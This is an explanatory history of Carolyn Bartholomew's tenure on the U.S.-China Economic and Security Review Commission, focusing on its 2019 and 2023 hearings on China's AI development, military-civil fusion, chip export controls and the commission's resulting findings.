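# Carolyn Bartholomew and the U.S.-China Commission's hearings on AI, 2019 to 2024

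## The commission, its hearings and Bartholomew's role

Carolyn Bartholomew is a lawyer and former congressional aide who sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission from the 2004 through the 2023 report cycles. The commission is a bipartisan, twelve-member body that advises Congress on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. It holds public hearings and sends Congress an annual report, usually in November. Bartholomew chaired it in 2019 and 2023, when it held hearings that covered China's work on artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2024, a year after she signed her last annual report, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains.

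### Mandate and members

Congress created the commission on October 30, 2000, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, and let it take over staff and offices from the earlier Trade Deficit Review Commission. Under its charter, the commission must "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on how the economic relationship with China affects American security. Its annual report is due by December 1 and must discuss eleven subjects, including the strategy and budget of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA); investment in both directions; Chinese cyber operations; and the movement of factories, research and intellectual property to China.

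AI is not one of the eleven, but it falls under them, mostly through two ideas in the charter, dual-use technology and export controls. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that sorts holiday photographs may also pick out tanks in satellite pictures. Export controls require a license to sell listed technology to foreign buyers, or forbid the sale. The charter requires the commission to judge whether American export control law is adequate with regard to China.

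The Speaker and minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate each choose three commissioners, who need expertise in national security and U.S.-China relations. The Senate's president pro tempore formally makes the Senate appointments on the two leaders' recommendation. Each party's leaders therefore fill six seats, whichever party holds the majority. Commissioners serve terms of about two years that end on December 31, and the leaders may reappoint them.

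The commission issues a report with recommendations, which Congress may ignore. It may hold hearings, administer oaths and obtain information from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other federal agencies, and its members hold security clearances. The hearings clause of its charter does not grant subpoena power. The commission cannot pass laws, write regulations, refuse export licenses or block investments.

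### From hearing to annual report

The commissioners begin each cycle by choosing subjects, and the charter gives them wide discretion. For 2023, for example, the last cycle that Bartholomew chaired, they chose to hold seven hearings on subjects as varied as Chinese schooling, relations with Europe and defense technology. The commission's *2023 Report to Congress* states that 67 witnesses testified.

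Two commissioners co-chair each hearing. They open it and introduce the panels, while the staff handle much of the preparation. An archived staff page lists Daniel Peck as the executive director, in charge of the hearing cycle and the production of the annual report, with eighteen full-time professional staff. The commission announces each hearing in the Federal Register; a notice for a March 2017 hearing was published two weeks before the event.

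Witnesses come from universities, think tanks, companies and government. Each submits a written statement and then has seven minutes to speak. The written statements are much longer, so quoting only the spoken part of a hearing leaves out most of what a witness put on the record. *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), the transcript of the April 2023 hearing, contains statements by Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Her spoken statement takes up about three pages and her written statement about twenty.

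After the statements, the commissioners question the panel. They can also send questions afterward, and four of the ten witnesses at the April 2023 hearing supplied written answers, which appear at the back of the transcript. People can also contribute without appearing in person. Christoph Hebeisen, of the security firm Lookout, was not on a panel at the February 2024 hearing, but the record includes his statement.

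The commission then posts the transcript. It may also write to the leaders of Congress about a particular hearing, as Bartholomew and her vice chairman, Dennis Shea, did in April 2017. In their letter, which opens the transcript of *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech* (2017), they promised that the annual report would examine the same issues in greater depth.

The hearings provided only part of the evidence for the commission's 2023 report. Commissioners and staff also drew on their own research, on briefings from executive agencies, intelligence officials and foreign governments, and on a trip to Belgium, Germany and Lithuania. Some of the briefings were classified, and the commission may put what it learned from them in a classified annex. Public documents therefore may not include all the evidence behind a conclusion.

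The text of the 2023 report was current as of October 6. All twelve commissioners voted to approve it, and Bartholomew and the vice chairman, Alex Wong, sent it to Congress on November 14, the date that the *Notice of Open Public Event* (2023) had set for its public release. It contained 30 recommendations, and the commissioners identified ten as the most important. Their letter gives a vote count only for the report as a whole, not for individual findings or recommendations. The unanimous vote is good evidence that no commissioner found the report unacceptable, but weaker evidence that all twelve would have written any given sentence themselves.

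### Testimony and findings

A key finding is a conclusion about the facts that the commission adopts in its annual report. A recommendation is an action it asks Congress to take. Testimony is neither, since the witness alone is responsible for it and the commissioners never vote on it. A commissioner's opening remarks are also neither, and express only the view of that member, who has one of the commission's twelve votes.

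In 2017, for example, the commission's technology hearing contributed to a section of the annual report whose findings went well beyond the hearing's program. Commissioners Katherine Tobin and Daniel Slane co-chaired the hearing on March 16, where nine witnesses testified on computing, robotics and biotechnology. Addison Snell, chief executive of the market research firm Intersect360 Research, told the commissioners that China had the two most powerful supercomputers in the world. The faster, TaihuLight in Wuxi, had a benchmark speed of 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations per second, and the other, in Guangzhou, reached 34 petaflops. The next three machines belonged to U.S. Department of Energy laboratories and ran at 14 to 18 petaflops.

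In that autumn's annual report, the chapter on China's high-tech development opened with a section titled *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*. One of the section's key findings repeats the testimony that China had the two fastest supercomputers, and adds that China was on track to have the next generation of machines by 2020, compared with 2021 for the United States. The testimony supported the finding, but the commission evidently also knew about the two supercomputers from its own preparation, since Tobin's opening statement had made the same claim about them before any witness spoke.

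Another key finding in the section is that China, led by the search company Baidu, was "now on par with the United States in artificial intelligence." The commission attributed this partly to government support and partly to Chinese activity in the United States, including research institutes, recruitment and investment in startups. But the March 2017 hearing can hardly be counted as a hearing on AI. Its three panels covered computing, industrial and military robotics, and biotechnology, and neither the co-chairs' opening statements nor the letter to Congress mentions AI. A robotics witness could well have mentioned it, but the section lists contracted research, consultations with officials and experts, and open-source analysis as sources alongside the hearing, and such a broad finding probably came more from the research and consultations.

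It does bear on compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Supercomputers are not the same thing, since Snell mostly gave examples of their use in science, industry and national security. But Snell raised the question of which country has the most powerful machines, and people debating AI later asked a similar question about chips.

The section's two recommendations depended on Congress to act. In one, the commission asked Congress to direct the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, to identify where the United States was falling behind China and to write a strategic plan, updated every two years. In the other, it asked Congress to have the Federal Bureau of Investigation warn academics, businesses and investors about the risks of Chinese partners.

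### Bartholomew and the chair

Before joining the commission, Bartholomew worked on Capitol Hill as counsel, legislative director and chief of staff to Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, according to the commission's biography of her. She also worked for the House Intelligence Committee and Representative Bill Richardson. She has a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in anthropology from Duke. The biography lists trade, human rights, terrorism and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction among her areas of expertise. It doesn't list AI or computing, which is unsurprising because she was appointed in the early 2000s.

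The commission's roster of former members first lists Bartholomew in the 2004 cycle. It lists her as chairman in six cycles (2007, 2009, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023) and as vice chairman in six others. A later biography from Radio Free Asia, whose board she joined in 2021 and went on to chair, lists only five turns as chairman, but the roster is more reliable because it names the chairman for each cycle.

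The chairman has few special powers. The members elect the chairman from among themselves, and the chairman's vote counts the same as anyone else's. Under the charter, the chairman can call meetings, hire temporary help, and authorize foreign travel, which the vice chairman can do as well. By custom the chairman also signs the report's letter to Congress. A chairman can shape a particular hearing by serving as one of its co-chairs, as Bartholomew did in April 2023, but other commissioners do that too. Her influence on the commission's view of AI would have come mainly from her long service, from the hearings she helped to run, and from persuading colleagues, which the public record documents poorly.

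Bartholomew left the commission between November 14, 2023, when she signed its annual report, and February 1, 2024. The transcript of the February 1 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists seven members in all, with Robin Cleveland as acting chairman, and does not include Bartholomew.

Bartholomew's last term most likely ended on December 31, 2023. The commission's 2009 membership page lists one of her terms as ending on the last day of 2009, and her biography lists another as ending on the last day of 2017. Counting forward from there in two-year terms gives the end of 2023. Wong and three other members from the 2023 cycle were also missing from the February list, which looks more like several terms expiring together than a dispute over one person. On February 5, 2024, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries,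 appointed Jonathan Stivers, a former commissioner. Stivers may have taken Bartholomew's seat, since Pelosi had appointed her from the same office, but Jeffries's letter to the Speaker, *Communication from the Democratic Leader* (2024), does not name a predecessor.

The main change for Bartholomew in 2024 was that she no longer had a vote on the commission. The commission's roster and transcripts don't include a reason for her departure. She may have declined another term, or Jeffries may have wanted someone new. Her absence from the chair needs no special explanation, because the post had changed hands every year since 2017 and she had held it only in odd-numbered years.

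### The hearings on AI

Three hearings between 2019 and 2024 matter most for the commission's position on AI. The title of the earliest, as listed in the commission's *Hearings Archives*, includes the phrase "military-civil fusion," China's policy of linking civilian firms, universities and research to military programs. The policy worries the commission because it weakens the distinction between civilian and military users, on which much technology trade depends. An American company may sell to, or do research with, a civilian partner in China and find that the PLA benefits. The full title of the 2023 hearing also refers to investment screening, which is government review of foreign investment at home, or of domestic investment abroad, for security risk. Export controls cover the sale of technology, while screening is meant to cover investment and the know-how that tends to come with it.

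| Date | Hearing | Chairman of the commission | Hearing co-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 7, 2019 | Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion | Carolyn Bartholomew | Not named in the hearings archive |
| April 13, 2023 | China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies | Carolyn Bartholomew | Carolyn Bartholomew and Alex Wong |
| February 1, 2024 | Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition | Robin Cleveland (acting) | Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel |

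None of the three hearings was about AI alone. In 2019 the commission considered it alongside new materials and energy, and in 2023 alongside missiles, space systems and submarines. In 2024 one of the three panels covered military uses of AI together with quantum technology, while the other two covered Chinese information technology products in the United States and commercial uses of emerging technologies. The number of witnesses who discussed AI in any depth is therefore much smaller than the witness totals in the annual reports.

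## The June 2019 hearing on China's AI ambitions

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held the fifth hearing of its 2019 cycle on June 7 in a Senate office building. Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland and Commissioner Thea Lee co-chaired it. Three of the nine witnesses spoke about AI, and their panel takes up more than a hundred pages of the commission's transcript, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019).

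Both co-chairs gave their views before any witness spoke. Lee said that China's government planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that its drive for a "decisive advantage" in this and other technologies was a significant threat. Cleveland warned that American universities and companies could become "unwitting partners" in military-civil fusion. The first witness began by arguing that people exaggerated China's strength in AI.

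Bartholomew asked the AI witnesses no questions. Partway through the session, Cleveland announced that seven commissioners still wanted to speak. Six did, and the seventh was evidently Cleveland, who ran out of time. Two witnesses greeted a "Madam Chairman," but they may have written the greeting in advance, so it is weak evidence that Bartholomew was in the room.

The first witness, Jeffrey Ding, was a doctoral researcher who led work on China at Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. The second, Helen Toner, was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group founded in January 2019. The third was Elsa Kania, who testified again in 2023. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, a summary of their testimony, describes all three as part of CSET, and Ding and Toner had co-written an article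 in 2018 on the dangers of treating AI as an arms race. Because of these ties, their agreement on a point is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected witnesses would be.

### China's position in 2019

Ding argued that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. He blamed the contrary belief on an "AI abstraction problem", in which people used "AI" for anything from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones and so could not say what China was supposed to be winning. He instead compared the two countries more narrowly, by what each put into research and got out of it, by layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and by separate fields such as facial recognition.

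| Measure in Ding's testimony | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications later filed in other countries | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| AI workers, broadly defined | 39,200 | 78,700 |
| Share of the world's AI experts, narrowly defined | 2% | 41% |
| Share of AI open-source software, by home of main developers | 13% | 66% |
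| Share of funding for AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| Facial recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | Under 150 |
| Military patents on autonomous or unmanned systems, 2003 to 2015 | Under 100 | Over 700 |

China already led in the number of AI patents and papers, but Ding said that subsidies inflated its patent count by more than 20 percent and that other researchers cited its papers less. He also distinguished practitioners, who can apply existing AI packages, from experts, who can lead original research. China ranked second in the world in practitioners but was far behind in experts.

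Ding said the United States also had a "decisive advantage" in many business applications, which he attributed to corporate culture and more standardized data. CSET's summary instead mentions China's comparative success in adopting business applications, but the testimony is the better guide to his views. He credited China with strengths in facial recognition, Chinese-language processing and startup funding.

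This evidence varies in quality. Ding criticized a House subcommittee for using China's total research spending as evidence about its AI spending. Yet he supported his own claim of an American corporate lead with the total research budgets of software and computing companies. Of the top twenty companies, twelve were American and three were Chinese. The last two rows of the table are raw patent counts, a measure he had just warned against. The talent figures are better supported, because researchers at Tsinghua University, using their own method, also ranked China second for its whole talent pool and only sixth for top talent.

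Commissioner Roy Kamphausen asked whether Ding was engaging in "special pleading" for the West, and what Chinese scholars would reply. Ding answered that Chinese analysts tended to play down China's advantages, and that his open-source figures came from a Chinese government white paper. That source doesn't fully rule out bias, because its contributors may have had reasons to make the gap look large. They included the technology companies Baidu and Huawei, and they called open-source software an area that China had to fight for.

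Chips and compute got little attention. None of Ding's comparisons measured either one, and chips came up mostly as a Chinese weakness. In his written statement, Ding quoted Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told Chinese leaders in 2018 that American sanctions on the telecommunications company ZTE showed the danger of importing core components. Ding also noted that China's semiconductor fund had spent only a fraction of its $150 billion and had not produced advances at the frontier. But when Kamphausen pressed him to argue the other side, Ding said that a shift toward chips customized for AI might give newcomers an opening, and that China might spread new inventions through its economy faster, even if Americans kept making them.

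The panel came closest to treating compute as a strategic resource in an exchange about self-driving cars. Commissioner Michael Wessel worried about the theft of driving data. Ding pointed out that Waymo, Google's sister company, had logged millions of its miles in simulation. He said China's larger number of users might matter less if developers could use compute to generate the data they needed.

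China's official targets were much more ambitious than Ding's assessment of its position. Its 2017 national plan called for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) by 2030. Ding expected parts of the plan to fall short, as earlier industrial plans had. He told the commission that leaving American policy unchanged would be defensible. If Congress wanted to act, he suggested lending to risky startups through the Defense Department, paying more attention to accidents with AI systems, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised lawmakers until 1995.

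### Open research and foreign talent

Toner objected to calling AI dual-use, a label she associated with rocketry and nuclear energy, where military uses make up a large share of the total. She preferred "general purpose technology," an economists' term for something that can change every sector, as electricity did. On that view, military uses would be a small part of AI's value, and broad limits on AI research would mostly affect harmless work.

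She expected such limits to backfire. American laboratories would slow down because they build on results that others publish freely, and researchers would leave for Canada, Britain or, in some cases, China. Her example of ordinary collaboration was a set of 40 research grants that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had announced in December 2018. Chinese institutions received 23 of them, for work on subjects such as machine translation and rehabilitation.

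Toner did accept some controls, and urged the commission to borrow three tests from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America. Under these tests, a technology deserves tighter control if it is essential to military systems, if only a small group of experts in the United States or friendly countries understands it, and if the United States is ahead and any other producers have similar export controls. She thought that the vast majority of AI research met none of them. In the next panel, Commissioner Carte Goodwin repeated the tests and asked the witnesses whether any new materials would meet them.

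Toner considered talent more important than secrets. Among computer scientists working in the United States, 59 percent of those with doctorates and 51 percent of those with master's degrees were born abroad. More than 85 percent of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computer science and engineering said they intended to stay, and nearly as many stayed. These figures run only to 2015, before the visa delays she complained about, so they don't show how much talent the United States had lost by 2019. She asked Congress to lift the caps on work visas or green cards for AI workers, create a clear path from student status to permanent residence and shorten processing times. Restricting the flow of Chinese talent, she wrote, would be "a dream come true for the Chinese government."

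The commissioners were less comfortable with openness. James Talent, a former senator, feared that Beijing would let Americans develop the foundational technology and then steal it. Toner agreed that this was a concern, but said AI differed from rocket fuel, whose formula a researcher could take home and use at once. Developers everywhere, including in China, built their systems with TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook. A visiting researcher who copied the software would not gain the influence that came from its wide use.

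Commissioner Kenneth Lewis asked how many Chinese students and researchers were working on AI in the United States, and no witness could tell him. Toner recalled a figure of about 20 percent for workers in Silicon Valley. Lewis replied, "Twenty percent doesn't tell me anything." He then asked whether the Chinese students and researchers might take what they learned back to China. Toner answered that researchers published almost all interesting AI work online, so students gained little by traveling that they could not have read at home.

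This is the weakest part of Toner's case. If skilled people are as valuable as she argued, they must know things that are not in the published papers, and those who go home take that knowledge with them. An hour later, Richard Silberglitt of RAND, a research organization, raised the same problem in materials science, warning that collaboration could pass on "tacit knowledge." Toner's best reply is her figure on how many students stay, which implies that the United States gains more than it loses. There is still some loss, and she accepted that the United States should turn away a very small minority of applicants with strong ties to worrying institutions.

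Kania put more weight on the risk, citing an estimate that several thousand Chinese military scientists had studied or done research abroad, some of them hiding their affiliation. But she too wanted to keep immigration open. She proposed that the government identify the organizations that recruit talent for Beijing, brief universities on the risks, and review past cases in which investigators had wrongly accused scientists. Nobody on the panel argued for ignoring either openness or security, but the witnesses disagreed with Talent and Lewis about how much openness to give up for security.

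Toner and Kania disagreed more mildly about data. Toner thought people exaggerated when they called data "the new oil," because a system learns only from data relevant to its task. Shopping records that help a company predict purchases are of little use for guiding a submarine. She added that the United States had more military bases and sensors than China, and so more military data. Kania agreed in part but worried about particular kinds of data, especially Americans' genetic and medical records.

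On technical standards, Toner reported that Chinese organizations had published a long white paper in January 2018 and hosted an international standards meeting that April. She did not think either was close to producing rules that engineers would widely adopt. She wanted Congress to give more resources to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Much of the discussion elsewhere concerned ethical principles, which she found too general. Engineers still had no good way to tell when an AI system was reliable enough for safety-critical work.

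### From civilian laboratories to the PLA

Kania discussed "intelligentization," the PLA's term for building AI and related technologies into its forces and command. She traced much of the PLA's interest to March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go and Chinese officers began to ask what such a system could do for a commander. In October 2017, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA to speed up the work.

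She described several ways civilian AI could reach the armed forces. Companies could sell to the PLA or supply it with services. Yunzhou-Tech, a private maker of unmanned boats, tested a swarm of them in 2018 and displayed a model armed with four missiles, designed to fire only under human control. The PLA Air Force tried out delivery companies' drones for carrying supplies to troops. Baidu set up a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense conglomerate, to apply AI to military command systems.

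Universities provided research and recruits. Tsinghua was reportedly building a laboratory for military AI with support from the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and the Beijing Institute of Technology had picked 30 students for a class on intelligent weapons. Much of the money came from "guidance funds," which combine state money with private venture capital. One national fund for military-civil fusion raised 30.2 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) in its first round in 2016.

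Kania did not think the system worked smoothly. She told Commissioner Andreas Borgeas that Xi would not have needed to lead a commission on military-civil fusion himself if the bureaucracy had been cooperating. In her written statement, she listed many other obstacles. The PLA had trouble recruiting technical staff, kept its data in separate bureaucracies, had not fully revised its doctrine since 1999 and had no recent combat experience. Its officers had to spend time on political indoctrination. China was still weak in semiconductors, although she thought its recent progress in AI chips was more promising.

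The PLA's backwardness could also be an advantage. In *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019), published three days after the hearing, Kania told Air Force Times that AI appealed to the PLA partly because the PLA had "fewer legacy systems." A military with fewer old weapons to maintain can design new ones around AI from the start.

Commissioners Michael McDevitt and Lewis each asked for the source of her claim that the PLA aimed to surpass the American military. She cited remarks by Xi going back to 2014, a senior general and a 2017 PLA textbook. In the passages she quoted, Xi urged the PLA to surpass its "predecessor" and did not name the United States. Her reading is the natural one, but it is an interpretation, as she acknowledged when she said that the textbook referred to the United States "implicitly."

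Kania's evidence was stronger on what the PLA wanted than on what it could do. She relied on speeches, plans, patents, tests and public displays, and she noted that militaries have reasons to show off their systems, sometimes to mislead. When Toner suggested that China had not yet had significant success, Kania pointed to its hypersonic weapons and its use of machine learning to analyze satellite data.

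Talent asked whether Kania and Ding disagreed, since Kania had described rapid progress and Ding a large American lead. Both said no. Ding had tried to measure current capabilities, while Kania was looking at a PLA that might pull ahead in years or decades. That explains most of the difference, but they also differed on policy. Ding thought Congress could reasonably leave things as they were, and Kania wanted it to consider raising support for science to Cold War levels.

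Toner and Kania disagreed more openly about Xinjiang, where the Chinese government was carrying out mass surveillance and repression of the Uyghurs. Toner said people overstated AI's part in this, since the police relied on widely available software, checkpoints and phone searches. She feared that a focus on AI would lead Congress to the wrong remedies. Kania believed surveillance technology was central to the repression, and that people's fear of it was real even where the systems were incomplete. Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler then asked Toner whether she would bar American investment in the Chinese companies involved. She first said she did not know enough to answer. After Fiedler compared the technology to cattle prods, which everyone agreed deserved sanctions, she said a ban should probably be "at the top of the list" of responses.

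### The letter to Congress

Bartholomew's clearest contribution to the record is a June 26 letter that she and Cleveland sent to the leaders of Congress. They wrote that the hearing had assessed China's capabilities, the possible military uses of the technologies, and China's ambitions to shape global rules for them "in ways that disadvantage the United States." They did not mention immigration or open research, the subjects on which the three AI witnesses had agreed most. The letter was a short notice of a hearing on three industries, so the omission is weak evidence of what the commissioners thought.

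They promised a fuller treatment in the annual report, as Bartholomew had done in 2017. At the hearing, Commissioner Lewis had already asked Kania to send the staff her sources on the PLA's aims, and Commissioner Talent had asked a witness on materials for a detailed case of successful commercialization that the report might include.

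## The April 2023 hearing and the 2023 findings on military AI

On April 13, 2023, Bartholomew opened the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* by listing fields in which the PLA was catching up with the American military. One was AI, where she saw "rapid progress," including in autonomous aircraft and underwater vehicles. She warned that military uses of commercial technology, especially AI, increasingly put the United States at risk. Export controls appeared to have held back Chinese fighter engines and submarine propulsion, and she hoped the witnesses would explain how to reform the controls to deal with commercial technology too.

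Her questions to the first panel did not mention AI. She asked Tai Ming Cheung, of the University of California, San Diego, whether the branches of the PLA competed for resources, who decided what to seek from Russia, and where military-civil fusion and innovation fitted in. Cheung answered that Xi Jinping concentrated on a few strategic programs while the services fought over the rest. Christian Curriden of RAND then contrasted missiles, which the PLA had ordered from the top and funded for decades, with drones, which private companies had made into attractive products before the PLA wanted them. The drone pattern worried Bartholomew because export controls aimed at military buyers may come too late. She ended by promising a written question about corruption.

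### Commercial AI and the PLA

Elsa Kania, who had testified on AI in 2019, described how the PLA had begun to copy American ways of buying technology. In 2017 its Central Military Commission launched the Agile Innovation Defense Unit in Shenzhen, probably modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The Shenzhen unit issues calls for technology, runs competitions and expects companies to deliver quickly, and it has supported work on drone swarms. Tianjin's local government partnered with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences to set up a center for AI and military-civil fusion. The PLA Rocket Force sponsored a contest in AI image recognition, which could help automate targeting.

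Kania was much less certain about results, telling the commissioners that she had no definitive answer on how large the effort was or whether it would succeed. She again cited the 30.2 billion yuan fund from her 2019 testimony, but warned that officials do not necessarily invest the sums they announce. Chinese experts had estimated that only 2 percent of the country's private high-technology companies worked on defense projects as of 2019, mostly in support roles. Kania thought the share had since grown, though the data were incomplete, and pointed out that a few good suppliers could matter more than the total number.

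Commissioner Jacob Helberg asked Kania whether Sequoia Capital and other American venture capital firms were inadvertently helping the PLA, citing reports that they were funding Chinese competitors of OpenAI. Kania would not comment on particular investments, but said that any investment in China carried that risk without oversight, and that the government should screen investment in sensitive fields such as AI. Curriden added that restrictions also have costs for American companies.

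Commissioner Michael Wessel raised the problem of open research, as commissioners had in 2019. Kania again defended openness, especially for early-stage science. Curriden favored restricting purely military technologies such as stealth, but found dual-use research a harder case. He said he would much rather have China behind and stealing from the United States than the reverse.

### Allen on data and chips

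Gregory Allen ran the AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, and had previously directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In his written statement to the commission, he argued that China's most significant security use of AI was the surveillance of its own people, above all in Xinjiang. That work had given money, data and practice to companies such as SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, and had taught officials how to run large AI programs.

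Allen thought the PLA benefited only indirectly. Like Helen Toner in 2019, he stressed that data gathered for one task are seldom useful for another. He added that armed forces have few chances to collect the right data in peacetime. He wrote that China might have no data advantage over the United States in missile targeting or drone navigation.

He also warned that unclassified evidence on the PLA's use of AI was limited. He had attended a 2018 speech by Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms maker NORINCO, who predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. The published transcript of the session omitted Zeng, which Allen took as a likely sign of censorship. Allen's other main example was the Blowfish A2, an armed drone whose manufacturer advertised that it could carry out strikes autonomously. Both are good evidence of ambition, but they provide little evidence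 of what the PLA could do in 2023.

Allen's testimony centered on compute, which the 2019 witnesses had barely discussed. Developers train almost all AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, had 95 percent of China's GPU market in September 2022. Nvidia's customers also depend on its CUDA software, so a Chinese competitor would need to replace years of programming work as well as the chip.

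The Commerce Department had used this dependence in the export controls it issued on October 7, 2022. Allen described five parts. The first four cut China off from high-end AI chips, American chip design software, chipmaking machines and the components China would need to build such machines itself. The fifth aimed to stop allies from supplying what the United States withheld. Earlier policy had informally tried to keep Chinese chipmaking two generations behind, but the new controls sought to hold it at its existing level.

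### What controls could achieve

Allen believed the controls could seriously slow Chinese AI if the government enforced them. He considered chipmaking machines the easiest part to police because they are large and need support after the sale, while chips are easier to smuggle. But analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of most export controls, worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Their databases crashed so often that the same search might give two different results.

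Allen and his CSIS colleagues recommended an extra $44.6 million a year for BIS: $25 million to modernize its technology, $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions, and $1.2 million for classified workspace. Allen expected the new technology to make analysts five to ten times as productive. That estimate is hard to check in advance, but the case for more money holds without it, because BIS checked how buyers used the goods for only 1,030 of the 41,446 licenses it issued in fiscal year 2021, or about 2.5 percent.

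Kania was more doubtful. She told Commissioner Aaron Friedberg that the chip restrictions were causing "a lot of near-term pain," but later in the same answer she predicted limited effects in the near to medium term. She worried most that the restrictions would push Beijing to spend whatever it took to end its dependence.

The other witnesses' views on export controls differed according to the technology they studied. Kevin Pollpeter of the Center for Naval Analyses thought China's missile and space programs had come too far for export controls to stop them. Chad Ohlandt of RAND was more hopeful because Western jet engine manufacturers, in guarding their methods from one another as trade secrets, had accidentally kept them from China too. He thought governments could do the same deliberately with chips if Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential equipment, took part.

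The last panel dealt with policy. Cordell Hull, a former acting head of BIS, called export controls a "time-limited solution." *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*, the section of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2023 annual report that drew on the hearing, quotes him, and the commission concluded that the controls could at best delay China. Martijn Rasser, of the Dutch due diligence firm Datenna, blamed weak coordination among allies on their different views of the challenge from China.

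Emily Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, discussed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investment in the country. Congress had widened the committee's powers in 2018, but she said CFIUS lacked the capacity to use them fully. CFIUS also has no general power over American investment in China, the subject of Helberg's questions. President Biden took a first step toward restricting that investment in an executive order on August 9, 2023. The Treasury's initial proposal would ban investment in AI software designed exclusively, or perhaps primarily, for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, so it would probably not cover a general-purpose rival to OpenAI.

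Hull's and Kania's doubts mostly concern the long run, while Allen's proposals concern the next few years, so all three could be right. It is harder to tell whether China could soon make its own advanced chips, but by autumn there was some evidence that it could. Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, well beyond the 14-nanometer limit in the American rules (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips).

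The commission reported two explanations. Analysts may have underestimated SMIC before the controls began, or the controls may have had gaps. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, argued that most of the tools for making 7-nanometer chips can plausibly serve a 28-nanometer line, so a factory could buy them for the older chips and then use them to make 7-nanometer ones. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School had thought that few of SMIC's chips were usable, but he changed his mind in September after industry insiders told him that equipment was still getting through. The continued flow of equipment supports Allen's complaint about enforcement but counts against his view that machines were the easy part. It offers weaker support for Kania's fear of self-reliance, since SMIC still seemed to depend on foreign machines.

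### Talent and the spread of technology

Earlier that spring, Commissioners Robin Cleveland and Reva Price had chaired a hearing on China's education system and workforce. Jeffrey Ding, by then a professor at George Washington University, testified there that a country's ability to spread new technology through its economy matters as much as its ability to invent it. He argued that China was poor at spreading technology, though he had raised the opposite possibility in 2019.

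Commissioner Carte Goodwin asked in April whether Ding's argument applied to defense. Cheung said it did. He cited Chinese defense officials' claim that only 10 to 15 percent of their research led to products, compared with 60 to 70 percent in advanced industrial countries, though he called the figures questionable. Curriden said that universities had published many of the fundamental advances in AI, so the advantage would go to whoever turned them into military capabilities. Kania thought the answer varied by field and gave drones as an example of success.

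Allen's view was less comforting to Americans. He recalled that a Soviet physicist, Petr Ufimtsev, had done some of the basic research behind stealth aircraft, but the United States built them. Because China had moved quickly to adopt AI in government, he feared that this time the United States would do the research and China would put it to use. His evidence came largely from surveillance, a field with one wealthy customer and plenty of data. It does not refute Ding's point about the wider economy, and Ding had conceded that measures of invention might suit military questions better.

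The commission relied mostly on other sources when it discussed talent. It cited a 2019 study by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that about three quarters of a group of 2,800 elite Chinese AI engineers lived outside China, 85 percent of them in the United States. It also cited Allen for the claim that many of China's most talented engineers train abroad and look for work there. Allen made a more modest point in his written statement, that both countries were competing for too few researchers.

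### From testimony to findings

The commission's key finding on AI was that military-civil fusion "has made rapid progress in AI for defense applications by leveraging commercial advances." It added that investment and procurement patterns suggested the PLA wanted AI weapons that would counter specific American advantages.

The commission stated its finding more firmly than the testimony supported. Kania had described many new programs whose results she could not measure, and Allen had warned about the limits of public evidence. The commission probably held the view before the hearing, since Bartholomew had also used the words "rapid progress" before any witness spoke, though the phrase is common.

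The main text is more cautious and includes caveats that a member of Congress who read only the key findings would miss. The commissioners acknowledged China's shortages of combat data and engineers. On autonomous underwater vehicles, they wrote that the largest ran for only 24 hours on a battery, that underwater gliders had to surface to send information, and that the AI could not yet identify targets reliably.

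More of the evidence came from other research than from the hearing. Of the 83 numbered notes in the AI part, 21 cite testimony from April 13, nearly all of it by Allen or Kania, and 29 cite work written or co-written by Ryan Fedasiuk, who did not testify that day. One study he co-wrote for CSET identified 273 companies that supplied AI equipment to the PLA, only 22 of which were under American export controls or sanctions as of 2021. In another CSET study, American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips in public PLA purchase records.

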